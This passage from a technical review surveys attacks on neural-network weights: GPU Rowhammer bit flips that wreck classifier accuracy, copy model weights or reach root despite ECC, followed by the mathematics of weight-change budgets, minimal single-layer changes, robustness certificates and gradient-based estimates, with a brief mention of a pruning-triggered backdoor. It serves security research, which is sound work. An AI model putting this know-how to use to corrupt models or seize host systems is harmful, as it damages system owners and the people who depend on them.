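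They tested four of the upward flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts, each with a different randomly chosen weight over the weak cell, and reported the worst result. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit. Flipping either one could reduce ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to below 0.1%, and the other four models fell to 0.12% or less. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

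Reporting the worst of 50 attempts overstates how reliable a single flip is, but the attacker needed far fewer. With one of the exponent flips, the models had on average lost 20% of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. An attacker on this card could therefore do great damage without choosing a particular weight, provided the flip hit the right bit of the number. The card's flips were not useful against FP32 models, because none of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit.

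The attack assumes that attacker and victim share a GPU, so the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* names cloud service operators as the users most at risk. The researchers found no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server card with a different kind of memory.

### From one flip to the whole memory

Three attacks published in 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, flipped bits in page tables to gain wider access to the system. Page tables record which parts of physical memory each program may use, so a flip in the right entry can redirect a program to memory that doesn't belong to it.

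Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used such a flip to let an ordinary program edit its own page table, which gave it read and write access to all the memory on an A6000 GPU. They copied a language model's weights and stole cryptographic keys. They also cut classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by altering one instruction in a mathematics library, without changing any weights. They then used their access to the GPU to gain root access, meaning full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU (the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach) switched on.

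GeForge also reached root, but only with the IOMMU off. Accounts of GDDRHammer differ. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GDDRHammer doesn't lead to a root shell, while TechSpot describes kernel-level access to Linux systems. A later paper from the Toronto group lists GDDRHammer among the attacks that gain higher privileges with the IOMMU off.

### Error-correcting memory and its failure

All these attacks fail if the owner switches on error-correcting code (ECC), which Nvidia recommended in July 2025. With ECC, the card stores check bits alongside the data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the A6000, one byte of check bits appears to protect each 16 bytes of data. If one bit in a group flips, the card corrects it. If two flip, the card detects the error but can't repair it. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, so the card "corrects" that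 fourth bit and continues with wrong data.

Owners have reasons to leave ECC off. *GPUHammer* found that turning it on slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%, and cites a loss of about 6.5% of memory. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, hammers the rows next to the victim row much more intensively than earlier GPU attacks did. The counts below are for GPUs with ECC switched off.

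| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

There were so many flips that some fell close together. Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips in one 16-byte group and two cases of three flips in one group, most of them on the A5000.

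The A6000 was the only card the researchers could test with ECC on, because the other three belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the setting. Hammering the A6000 caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering, and one that it did not detect. The undetected error was enough to gain root access to the host, even with the IOMMU on. Each detected error stops all work on the card until someone resets it, but programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the error, so some of these errors also led to root access when the IOMMU was off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gained root access with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

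GPUThor produced no flips on the other cards that the researchers tried: a mobile RTX 3080, an A10, an A30, an RTX 4090, an L4, an L40 and several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation. They did not test the H100 or any card with GDDR7 memory. A negative result also does not prove that a card is safe. TechSpot reports that GDDRHammer affects Ada cards, and the A6000 yielded only eight flips in 2025.

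The Next Web reports that since August 2026 Nvidia has advised using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error counts and restricting untrusted programs.

### What a one-bit budget represents

The GPUHammer experiment comes closest to a single-bit attack, since one flip in one weight did the damage. But the chip determined the position and direction of the flip, and the attacker tried weights at random. Many published single-bit attacks search a model for its most damaging bit and assume that the attacker can flip it. That requires much more control over which bit flips than the A6000 allowed in 2025. GPUThor has since made suitable weak cells far easier to find on the same card, although more densely packed weak cells also make unintended flips more likely.

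A one-bit budget is too small for the DDR4 modules that Roy and colleagues tested. Their attacker made dozens or hundreds of flips and had to accept the fixed set that came with each memory page, so the number of pages would be a better measure of its budget.

With ECC on, a single flipped bit in a weight has no effect, because the card corrects it before the model uses the value. The one silent error that GPUThor produced on the A6000 left four wrong bits in a single 16-byte group, which can hold eight 16-bit weights. The smallest silent change an attacker can make is therefore likely to be several bits in a small cluster of weights. The researchers found only one such change in four days of hammering.

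An attacker who uses a single bit flip in a page table to gain control of memory can then write any values to the weights, as someone who edits the model file can, or change the program that uses them instead. A model that survives every possible one-bit change to its weights may therefore have no protection against this attack.

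## How the size of a weight change is bounded

Researchers limit a parameter attack by how many bits it flips, how many weights it changes, how far it moves them, or how much it shifts the model's behaviour. The choice matters because a change that is tiny by one measure can be very large by another.

### Six measures of one change

Take the mail filter again, and the spam message with four links and two exclamation marks. Suppose the spammer lowers the spam class's link and exclamation-mark weights by 0.04 each and raises the newsletter class's by the same amount. With one row per class and one column per feature, the change is

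$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.04 & -0.04 & 0 \\ 0.04 & 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The spam score falls from 2.00 to 1.76, the newsletter score rises from 1.60 to 1.84, and the message gets through.

| Budget | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the changed weights | 4 |
| L2, or Frobenius norm | Square every change, add them up, take the square root | 0.08 |
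| L-infinity | Take the largest change to any one weight | 0.04 |
| Rank | Count the independent rows of $\Delta W$ | 1 |
| Bit count | Count the stored bits that differ | 10 |
| Structured | Count the affected channels or layers | 2 channels, 1 layer |

The weight change has rank 1 because its second row is the first with the signs reversed. The bit count assumes INT8 storage with a step of 0.01. The four stored integers change from 25 to 21 (2 bit flips), 50 to 46 (3), 30 to 34 (4) and 10 to 14 (1).

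L0 and the number of flipped bits suit an attacker who needs extra effort for each change, as a Rowhammer attacker does. L2 and L-infinity suit an attacker who can write to all the weights but wants to keep the changes small. They also describe rounding errors, which change nearly every weight slightly.

A weight change can also be bounded by its rank. A rank-one change has the form $uv^{\top}$, as in the model editing that Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe, so it alters a layer's output on input $z$ by $u(v^{\top}z)$. However many weights it changes, its effect depends on the input only through the single number $v^{\top}z$. A higher rank lets the attacker treat more inputs independently. Evans and Tanner prove that the smallest one-layer change that alters the outputs for $k$ inputs and leaves the other outputs unchanged has rank at most $k$.

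Structured budgets are defined by parts of the model's architecture. Duan and colleagues use the term for coordinated changes to whole channels, filters or layers. A channel is the group of weights that computes one feature, which in the mail filter is one row of the matrix. The single-layer attack also has a structured budget, since the attacker can change only one layer but can change its weights by any amount.

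### Why the limits disagree

Each of the following changes makes the filter accept the same spam message as a newsletter.

| Change | Weights changed | L2 | L-infinity | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move four weights by 0.04 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Lower the spam link weight from 0.25 to 0.14 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Flip that weight's bit worth 16, giving 0.09 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
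| Flip that weight's sign bit, giving −1.03 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1 |

The change that is smallest in L2 needs the most bit flips. An attacker who can flip only one bit can't make it, but it is the only one of these changes that fits within an L2 budget of 0.1.

Some relations do hold. If a change touches $k$ weights, then

$$\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{k}\,\|\Delta\|_\infty$$

The number of changed weights is also at least the rank of the change and at most the number of flipped bits. But these relations are loose. In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes one bit and one weight, but the L2 size of the change is about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If each of 25 million weights moves by 0.001, the change has an L-infinity size of only 0.001 but an L2 size of 0.001 × √25,000,000 = 5.

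Small changes spread across many weights can do great harm. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) limited both the size of the change and the number of weights changed, and used the gradient to choose the direction of each change. Moving every weight of the image classifier ResNet-34 by 0.001 cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 72.5% to 22.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. When the attack could change only 100 weights, moving each by 0.1 left accuracy at 67.5%, while moving each by 1 reduced it to 0.1%. A model can therefore look safe when a few weights are changed but fail badly under small changes to many weights, or the reverse.

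### The in-range rule

*SBFA*, the single-bit attack on language models, introduced a limit that depends on the layer's own weights. Under this in-range rule, a changed weight must stay between the smallest and largest original weights of its layer:

$$w^{\,l}_{\min} \le w + \Delta w \le w^{\,l}_{\max}$$

The rule keeps an attack clear of range checks and numerical errors, and *TFL* adopts it too.

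For example, a layer's weights might run from −1 to 1 and include a weight of 0.5 stored in FP16. Flipping that weight's top exponent bit would give 32,768, which the rule forbids. The rule allows flipping the sign bit, which gives −0.5, or the lowest fraction bit, which gives about 0.5005.

Most exponent flips that enlarge a weight push it outside the layer's range. Those that shrink it normally keep it within range, but they change it by less than its own size. A floating-point sign flip changes it by twice its size. For a weight more than half as large as the layer's largest, every enlarging exponent flip is out of range, so the sign flip is usually the largest change allowed. But in a layer whose weights are all positive, the rule forbids every sign flip.

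Flipping the sign bit of an INT8 weight shifts it by 128 steps instead of negating it. The mail filter's weights run from −0.80 to 0.90, so the rule forbids a flip from 0.25 to −1.03 but allows one from 0.50 to −0.78. If a layer's integers span −127 to 127, flipping the sign bit of any non-zero weight keeps it in range, so the rule hardly restricts the attacker.

The rule can help or hinder a search. *SBFA* compares Rakin, He and Fan's older Bit-Flip Attack with and without it. On Qwen-1.8B, a language model stored in FP32, the unrestricted version crashed with a numerical error after four flips, when accuracy on a sentiment test was still 73%. The restricted version cut accuracy to 1% after 13 flips. On an eight-bit Llama model, the unrestricted attack did better, bringing accuracy on a multiple-choice test to zero in three flips, while the restricted one needed seven to reach 7%.

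A weight can change a lot and still stay within its layer's range, because one unusually large weight widens the range for the whole layer. The rule also doesn't limit how many weights can change.

### Limits on behaviour

An owner who never inspects the weights may still notice a change in the model's behavior. Many studies therefore limit the attack's side effects, either in addition to or instead of the size of the weight change.

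The loosest common limit concerns average accuracy. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, allow each weight to move by a small amount and require accuracy to stay almost the same. The attacker's aim is to make the network easier to fool with adversarial inputs. They score an attack as

$$\gamma_1(1-\gamma_2)$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the fraction of the original accuracy that survives and $\gamma_2$ is the fraction of the original robustness that survives, each capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 90% to 88% and accuracy on adversarial inputs falls from 50% to 10%, the score is 0.98 × 0.8, or about 0.78. Yu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a deep enough network has altered weights that keep its accuracy exactly and push its robustness below any chosen level. An accuracy test alone can therefore miss a serious attack.

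Stricter limits protect individual inputs. *Fault Sneaking Attack* minimises either the number or the size of the weight changes and preserves only the labels of those inputs, whereas Evans and Tanner preserve the exact scores. The difference can be large. The spammer's earlier edit to release only the four-link message changed the spam class's link weight by 0.20 and its bias by 1.25, an L2 size of 1.27. It preserved the labels of the two protected messages but not their scores.

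To preserve the scores too, the spammer could raise the link weight by 0.5 and the exclamation-mark weight by 1.5, and lower the bias by 5.5. The two protected messages keep their spam scores of 2.25 and 2.00, while the target's falls to 1.50, below its newsletter score of 1.60. The L2 size of the change is now 5.7. Splitting the change between the spam and newsletter classes reduces its size, but never below about 3.2. The smallest possible change therefore depends on how strictly the study protects other inputs.

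### The same function with different weights

L2 and L-infinity have a deeper problem, which is that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, set this out for ReLU networks while studying why trained networks work well on new data. For any positive $a$, ReLU($az$) equals $a$ times ReLU($z$), so

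$$\tfrac{1}{a}W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(aW_1x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$$

Multiplying one layer by $a$ and dividing the next by $a$ leaves every output unchanged. (If the first layer has biases, they need multiplying by $a$ as well.)

For example, a two-layer network has one weight per layer, and both weights equal 1. An input of 1 produces an output of 1, and an attacker wants to halve the output.

| Version | First weight | Second weight | Change needed in the first | Change needed in the second |
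|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled with $a = 10$ | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |

The two layers were equally fragile before rescaling. Afterwards, the second appears a hundred times more fragile than the first, although the network still computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues show that for any L2 budget, however small, the owner could shrink a layer until an attacker could set all its weights to zero within that budget.

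The obvious repair is to measure the change relative to the layer. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which perturbs weights during training to make models more robust, uses the limit

$$\|\Delta W_l\| \le \gamma\,\|W_l\|$$

for each layer $l$. In the example, halving the output takes a 50% change in either layer, before and after rescaling. The limit also allows for the fact that weights in some layers are typically larger than in others.

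But the scaling factor can differ between units in a layer. Suppose the first layer has two units, each with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 2. Lowering the output to 1 by changing only the first layer's weights requires a change of at least 50% of their L2 norm. Dividing the first unit's input weight by 10 and multiplying its output weight by 10 leaves the function the same, but the first layer's weights are now 0.1 and 1. Setting the 0.1 to zero then lowers the output to 1 with a change of only about 10% of the layer's norm.

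*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a training method with the same problem, shows that dividing by a layer's Frobenius norm fails for this reason. Dividing each change by the size of the individual weight works, because setting a weight to zero is then a 100% change whatever its scale. The drawback is that a weight of exactly zero could never change, and changes to very small weights count as large. *ASAM* adds a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability, which makes the invariance to scale only approximate.

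Another option is to measure changes along whole paths through the network. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the weights along every path from input to output, then defines the distance between two networks as the sum of the absolute changes in these products. In the two-unit network, switching off the first unit changes its path product from 1 to 0 in both versions, so the distance is 1 in both. The paper proves that the total change in the outputs is at most this distance times the largest input value or 1, whichever is larger. The proof requires that no weight changes sign, so it doesn't apply to sign-bit flips. It also doesn't cover the attention layers that language models use.

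Some weights in language models can also be rescaled without changing the model's output. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that attention multiplies two sets of weights, the queries and keys, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor cancels out. Similar pairs exist elsewhere in these models. Such rescaling does change the gradients, and it can produce any ranking of a model's components when a tool ranks them by gradient size.

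### Comparing layers and models

An absolute norm still describes an attack on one particular stored copy of a model. If a monitor raises an alarm when any weight moves by more than 0.01, an attacker avoiding the alarm must stay within that limit however the weights are scaled. But such norms can mislead when researchers use them to rank layers or models. In a five-layer test network, Evans and Tanner calculated that altering one prediction took a change of at least 0.421 in the first layer or 0.198 in the second. Halving the first layer's weights and doubling the second's would change these figures to about 0.21 and 0.40, reversing the order without changing any output.

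Comparisons between models need the same caution, because an equal change may be a much larger fraction of one model's weights than of another's. When Sun and colleagues moved every weight by 0.001, ResNet-34 lost most of its accuracy, while a translation model's score on a standard translation measure fell only from 35.33 to 33.62. This difference doesn't show that the translation model is inherently more robust.

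How much this distorts published comparisons depends on how unevenly real models are scaled. Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 balanced the paired attention weights in eight public models, so the imbalance there was small. But some compression tools deliberately rescale adjacent layers, and Duan and colleagues use secret rescaling as a defence, so two copies of one model can differ in scaling far more than ordinary training would suggest.

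Rescaling does not affect counts of changed weights or channels, or the rank of a change, as long as the size of the change has no limit. It can affect bit counts, because it alters what a given bit flip does. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight of 0.5 changes the weight to 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the weight is first multiplied by 4 to give 2.0, that bit is already 1, and flipping it changes the weight to zero. The in-range rule still holds when a floating-point layer is scaled uniformly by a power of two, but enlarging a single channel can widen the layer's range and allow flips in other channels that the rule previously forbade.

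## The smallest change in one layer that alters a prediction

If an attacker can change only a network's last layer, a short formula gives the smallest change that alters a given prediction. A similar formula covers an earlier layer if one can work backwards from the scores to that layer. For changes spread over several layers, researchers have only lower bounds and estimates.

### The last layer

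Let $z$ be the features entering the last layer, and let the true class $t$ lead its closest rival $p$ by a margin $m$. A change $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights alters the gap between the two scores by

$$(e_t - e_p)^{\top} \Delta W z$$

where $e_t$ is a column with a 1 in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. The attacker needs this to equal $-m$, which produces a tie. Going any further in the same direction flips the prediction.

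Each weight moves the gap at its own rate. The rates are the features $z$ for the true class's weights, $-z$ for the rival's and zero for everyone else's, so the L2 size of the whole list of rates is $\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the effect of a change is at most its own L2 size times the L2 size of the rates. The change must therefore satisfy

$$\|\Delta W\|_F \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\|z\|}$$

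The attacker reaches this minimum by moving every weight in proportion to its rate:

$$\Delta W = -\frac{m}{2\|z\|^2}\,(e_t - e_p)\,z^{\top}$$

This change is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The other classes are further behind, and making one of them overtake the predicted class would require a larger change.

If an attacker can change only one weight, the smallest change that alters the prediction is $m / \max_j |z_j|$, made to the weight on the feature with the largest absolute value. A single bias would have to change by $m$, because a bias acts like a weight on a feature that always equals 1.

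Take $z = (3, 0, 4)$ and $m = 2$. The length of $z$ is 5, so the smallest change to the layer is 2 / (√2 × 5), or about 0.283. It looks like this:

| Class | Change on feature 1 | Change on feature 2 | Change on feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | −0.12 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Rival | +0.12 | 0 | +0.16 |

The true class's score falls by 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1 point and the rival's rises by 1, which closes the gap of 2. An attacker who can change only one weight has to lower the true class's third weight by 2 / 4 = 0.5.

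The more features a layer has, the farther a single weight must move compared with a change spread across the whole layer. With 512 features of equal size, the single weight must move √(2 × 512) = 32 times as far as the whole-layer change does in L2. That may still be easy for an attacker who flips bits, depending on the number format. In the example, the single-weight threshold is 0.5, and an INT8 sign flip moves a weight by just over the size of the largest weight in the matrix. If no weight in the layer exceeds 0.49 in size, no single flip there can alter this prediction. In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit can move a weight by 10³⁸, which far exceeds the threshold.

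### Any single layer

Evans and Tanner extend the calculation to any layer $N$. Suppose someone has decided what scores the altered network should give on a set of inputs. The smallest change to the layer that produces them is

$$\Delta W_N^{*} = D\,Z^{\dagger}$$

The matrices $Z$ and $D$ each have one column per input. $Z$ holds the activations entering the layer, and $D$ holds the required change in the layer's weighted sums. To find $D$, one works backwards through the later layers from the desired scores to the weighted sums needed to produce them, then subtracts the layer's current sums. $Z^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $Z$, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix.

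For one input, the pseudoinverse is $z^{\top}/\|z\|^2$, and the size of the weight change is the length of the required output change divided by the length of $z$. In the example, the scores must move by −1 and +1, which is a change of length √2. Dividing by the length of $z$, which is 5, again gives 0.283.

$D$ depends on the layers after the attacked one, and it is small when a slight shift in the attacked layer's output is enough to change the predicted class. $Z^{\dagger}$ depends on the layers before the attacked one. Large activations make $Z^{\dagger}$ small, but it becomes large when the attacker has to treat similar inputs differently.

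Suppose the attacker in the example must also preserve every score on a second input, with features $(4, 0, 3)$. The weight change can now use only the part of $(3, 0, 4)$ that is perpendicular to $(4, 0, 3)$, which has length 1.4. The smallest change rises from 0.283 to √2 / 1.4, or about 1.01. If the second input had features $(0, 5, 0)$, the smallest change would stay at 0.283. If its features were $(6, 0, 8)$, a multiple of the first input's, no change to this layer's weights could alter one input's scores and preserve the other's, and the formula would give only a best compromise.

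Altering few predictions takes only a low-rank change because inputs whose scores stay the same have columns of zeros in $D$. If the attacker changes the scores of $k$ inputs, $D$ has at most $k$ non-zero columns, so its rank is at most $k$, and multiplying it by $Z^{\dagger}$ cannot raise the rank. Keeping the scores of thousands of other inputs fixed can make the change much larger, but changing the scores of one input still takes only a rank-one change.

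### Running the later layers backwards

The formula requires the later layers to be locally invertible, meaning that a layer's output can be recovered from the scores it leads to, at least near the current values. LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, does not prevent this by itself. Ordinary ReLU can, because a zero output could have come from any negative sum. The formula still works with ReLU if the sums are positive both before and after the change, since ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The matrices of the later layers must also be invertible.

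A layer usually has more units than there are classes, so several different changes to its output can lead to the same scores. The formula gives the true minimum only if it starts from the smallest of these changes. Pooling, which replaces a patch of activations with its maximum or average, also allows different changes to lead to the same scores. Evans and Tanner reverse pooling by filling each patch with the pooled value, which yields a change that works but may be larger than necessary.

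Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, apply the same weights at many positions in an image. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a fault in one stored weight therefore appears at every position that uses it. The formula covers this case if $Z$ has a column for each position in each image.

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a small five-layer classifier with LeakyReLU activations. For one input point, they calculated the smallest change in each layer that would lower the true class's score and raise the rival's, each by just over half the margin. They then trained one layer at a time to misclassify the point, with a penalty on the size of the change.

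| Layer | Calculated minimum | Flip found with a light penalty | Flip found with a 100 times heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | None |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | None |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | None |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 |

With the penalty doubled again, training flipped no predictions. No successful flip used a change smaller than the calculated minimum. The two results in the last column are the most informative because they came within 7% of that minimum. With the light penalty, training overshot and pushed the margin as low as −15, so those runs are a weak test of the minimum.

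The calculated figures are also minima for only one set of target scores. In the last layer, that set requires the smallest change. In earlier layers, reaching a different wrong answer might take a smaller change, so the calculated figures may not be the smallest changes that flip the prediction. The training runs could have found smaller changes but didn't, which is mild evidence that the choice of target mattered little here.

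Language models don't meet the invertibility assumption, so for Phi-2, which has 32 blocks of layers, Evans and Tanner replaced the exact backward step with a linear approximation based on gradients. By this estimate, later blocks were more sensitive to weight changes than earlier ones. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and they describe it as a tool for measuring sensitivity rather than a guarantee.

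### A lower bound for changes in many layers

A guarantee for changes in several layers at once needs a different approach, based on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can amplify a change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of classifiers that resist adversarial inputs, explains that a network with a known Lipschitz constant and large margins has a guarantee against small input changes. Evans and Tanner keep the input fixed and apply the same idea to changes in the weights.

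To alter the prediction, some rival must make up at least the margin $m$. The cheapest way is for the true class's score to fall by $m/2$ and the rival's to rise by $m/2$, so the list of scores must move by at least $m/\sqrt{2}$. If the scores can move by at most $L$ for each unit of weight change, then any change $\Delta\theta$ that alters the prediction satisfies

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

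Changing the last layer's weights by $\Delta W$ changes the scores by $\Delta W z$, whose length is at most $\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|z\|$. The constant $L$ is therefore $\|z\|$. In the example, $\|z\|$ is 5 and the bound is 0.283, which equals the exact answer.

No change smaller than the bound, to any or all of the layers that $L$ covers, can alter the prediction on this input. Each input has its own margin and constant. Larger changes might alter the prediction, but the bound does not prove that any of them will.

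In deep networks the threshold can be far too conservative. The usual bound on $L$ is the product of the largest amplifications of the later layers. This assumes that each layer's output lies exactly along the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive, which rarely happens. If the assumption doubles the estimate at each of ten layers, the certified threshold is 1,024 times too small.

The problem is milder when the later layers can be treated as a unit. Evans and Tanner did this in a ten-layer network without non-linear functions, where the later matrices multiply out to a single matrix. For single-layer changes, the bound followed the changes found by retraining much more closely than the worst case would suggest.

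They also applied the bound to a ResNet18 image classifier they had trained to develop a backdoor when pruned. For one input, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated constant about 564, which gives a threshold of about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change smaller than this threshold, and the prediction stayed the same. The prediction changed only at 17% pruning, when the L2 norm of the weight change was 0.0914, or 29 times the threshold. The looseness of the bound doesn't explain the whole gap, since pruning removes the smallest weights rather than changing the weights in the most harmful direction.

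Another reason 0.0032 is not a proven limit is that Evans and Tanner estimated the constant from the network's sensitivity at its current weights, and sensitivity can increase as the weights move. A proof needs an upper bound on sensitivity that holds throughout the region around those weights. The estimate is still useful for comparison. On Phi-2, whose matrices had a full rank of 2,560, it implied that compression to a rank of about 2,100 would leave the tested outputs unchanged, while the linear approximation gave a limit of about 1,900.

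### Earlier certificates

Two earlier methods compute upper bounds that do hold throughout a region. Both assume a limit on how much any one weight can change, called the L-infinity budget. In the last layer, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ does best by shifting every weight of the true class and its rival by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. This reduces the gap between the two classes' scores by $2\varepsilon\|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values. In the running example, the gap is 2 and the sum is 7, so the prediction is safe as long as no weight moves by more than 2 / (2 × 7), or about 0.143.

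*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended such guarantees to earlier layers by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For instance, if the allowed weight changes could bring a unit's sum $s$ anywhere between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0.75$s$ and 0.75($s$ + 1). The method carries these limits forward to the scores, then searches for the largest budget at which the lower limit on the true class's score is still above the upper limit on every other class's score. When $s$ is −1, the lower line gives −0.75 although the real output is zero, and this slack builds up from layer to layer.

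They compared the certified budgets with the changes made by *Fault Sneaking Attack*, which altered one layer at a time. These are the results for the last four layers of a ten-layer classifier of handwritten digits:

| Attacked layer | Certified budget | Largest weight change in the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | about 1,800 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | about 170 |
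| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | about 9 |

In layer 10, the method reduces to the exact last-layer formula for a single image, so the remaining ninefold gap probably arises because the attack must also keep other images' labels unchanged. In earlier layers, most of the gap must come from overly conservative certified budgets, because they shrink about 4,000-fold between layers 10 and 7 while the attack's changes shrink by less than half. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack sizes support a modest difference in that direction, but the certified budgets greatly exaggerate it.

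A simpler formula comes from Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. For a budget of $\varepsilon$ in layer $N$ of a network with $M$ layers, the gap between classes $t$ and $p$ can shrink by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|z_{N-1}\|_1\,\|w_t - w_p\|_1 \prod_{k=N+1}^{M-1} \|W_k\|$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_p$ are the two classes' rows in the last layer, and $\|W_k\|$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit of layer $k$. For changes in several layers, Tsai and colleagues add up one term per layer, using enlarged activations to allow for the changes in earlier layers. The formula is quick enough to compute that it can be included in training, but the product of norms makes it very conservative for early layers.

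None of these certificates suits an attacker who can flip only a few bits but may greatly change a weight by doing so. For example, one flip can turn a weight stored as the four-bit integer −1 into 7, −5, −3 or −2. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this case, BFAVerifier. It treats a vulnerable weight as an unknown within the range of its possible values and works out what scores could result. If those scores don't settle whether the prediction can change, the tool passes an exact version of the problem to an optimisation program.

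By default the attacker may alter one parameter, though the tests allow flips of up to four bits. The guarantee covers a region of inputs around an example. The method is complete, so with enough computing time it either proves safety or finds a successful flip. Zhang and colleagues proved most of the networks in their benchmark safe from the attacks considered. Those networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden units, far smaller than a language model, and either classified handwritten digits or advised aircraft on avoiding collisions.

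### Estimating the worst change from the gradient

For large models, researchers mostly estimate the damage instead of bounding it. Sun and colleagues define a model's vulnerability as the largest increase in its loss (its error on a set of examples) that any allowed change can cause. They allow changes to at most $n$ weights, with total size $\varepsilon$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, a small change $a$ raises the loss by approximately

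$$a^{\top} g = \sum_i a_i g_i$$

The change that maximises this sum alters only the $n$ weights whose gradients are largest in absolute value, moving each in the direction that raises the loss. Each weight moves by $\varepsilon$ under an L-infinity budget and in proportion to its gradient under an L2 budget.

Suppose three weights have gradients 0.5, −2 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in the L-infinity sense. Changing all three raises the loss by about 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. With a budget of one weight, the attacker lowers the second by 0.1, for an estimated increase of 0.2. In general, when $n = 1$ the estimate reduces to

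$$\varepsilon \max_i |g_i|$$

whichever norm measures the change. The best single weight is then simply the one with the largest gradient. If the attacker's loss is the margin with its sign reversed, the largest gradient in the last layer is the largest feature, $\max_j|z_j|$. The estimate is exact there, because the scores depend linearly on those weights, and it gives the same cost of $m/\max_j|z_j|$ as before.

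Random changes have little effect because, as Sun and colleagues prove, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient when a model has many parameters. To first order, the typical effect of a random change is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the worst case for $k$ parameters, or one five-thousandth for a model with 25 million. In one of their tests, changing 100 weights chosen by gradient by 0.1 each reduced a small network's score for analysing the grammar of sentences from 87.3 to 11.0. Changing 100 random weights by the same amount had almost no effect.

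Sun and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true worst case as the change shrinks, assuming the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth within the allowed region. The loss of a deep network generally isn't convex, and the error term in their theorem grows with the number of parameters. The estimate is also unreliable for bit flips that change a weight by a large amount.

A search based on gradients can miss a weight that feeds a switched-off ReLU unit. Suppose the unit computes ReLU($w$ − 1) for some input and $w$ is 0.5. Its output is zero and so is the gradient for $w$, yet raising $w$ to 3 would make the unit output 2. Practical searches for a single parameter have to deal with this weakness.

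### Weights that keep accuracy but lose robustness

Yu and colleagues' attack preserves a model's accuracy but weakens it against adversarial inputs. They also study when such an attack must exist. The 2023 version of their paper states that "nearly perfect" attacks of this kind exist under reasonable conditions, for both L-infinity and L0 budgets. The 2022 version gives the L-infinity theorems in detail.

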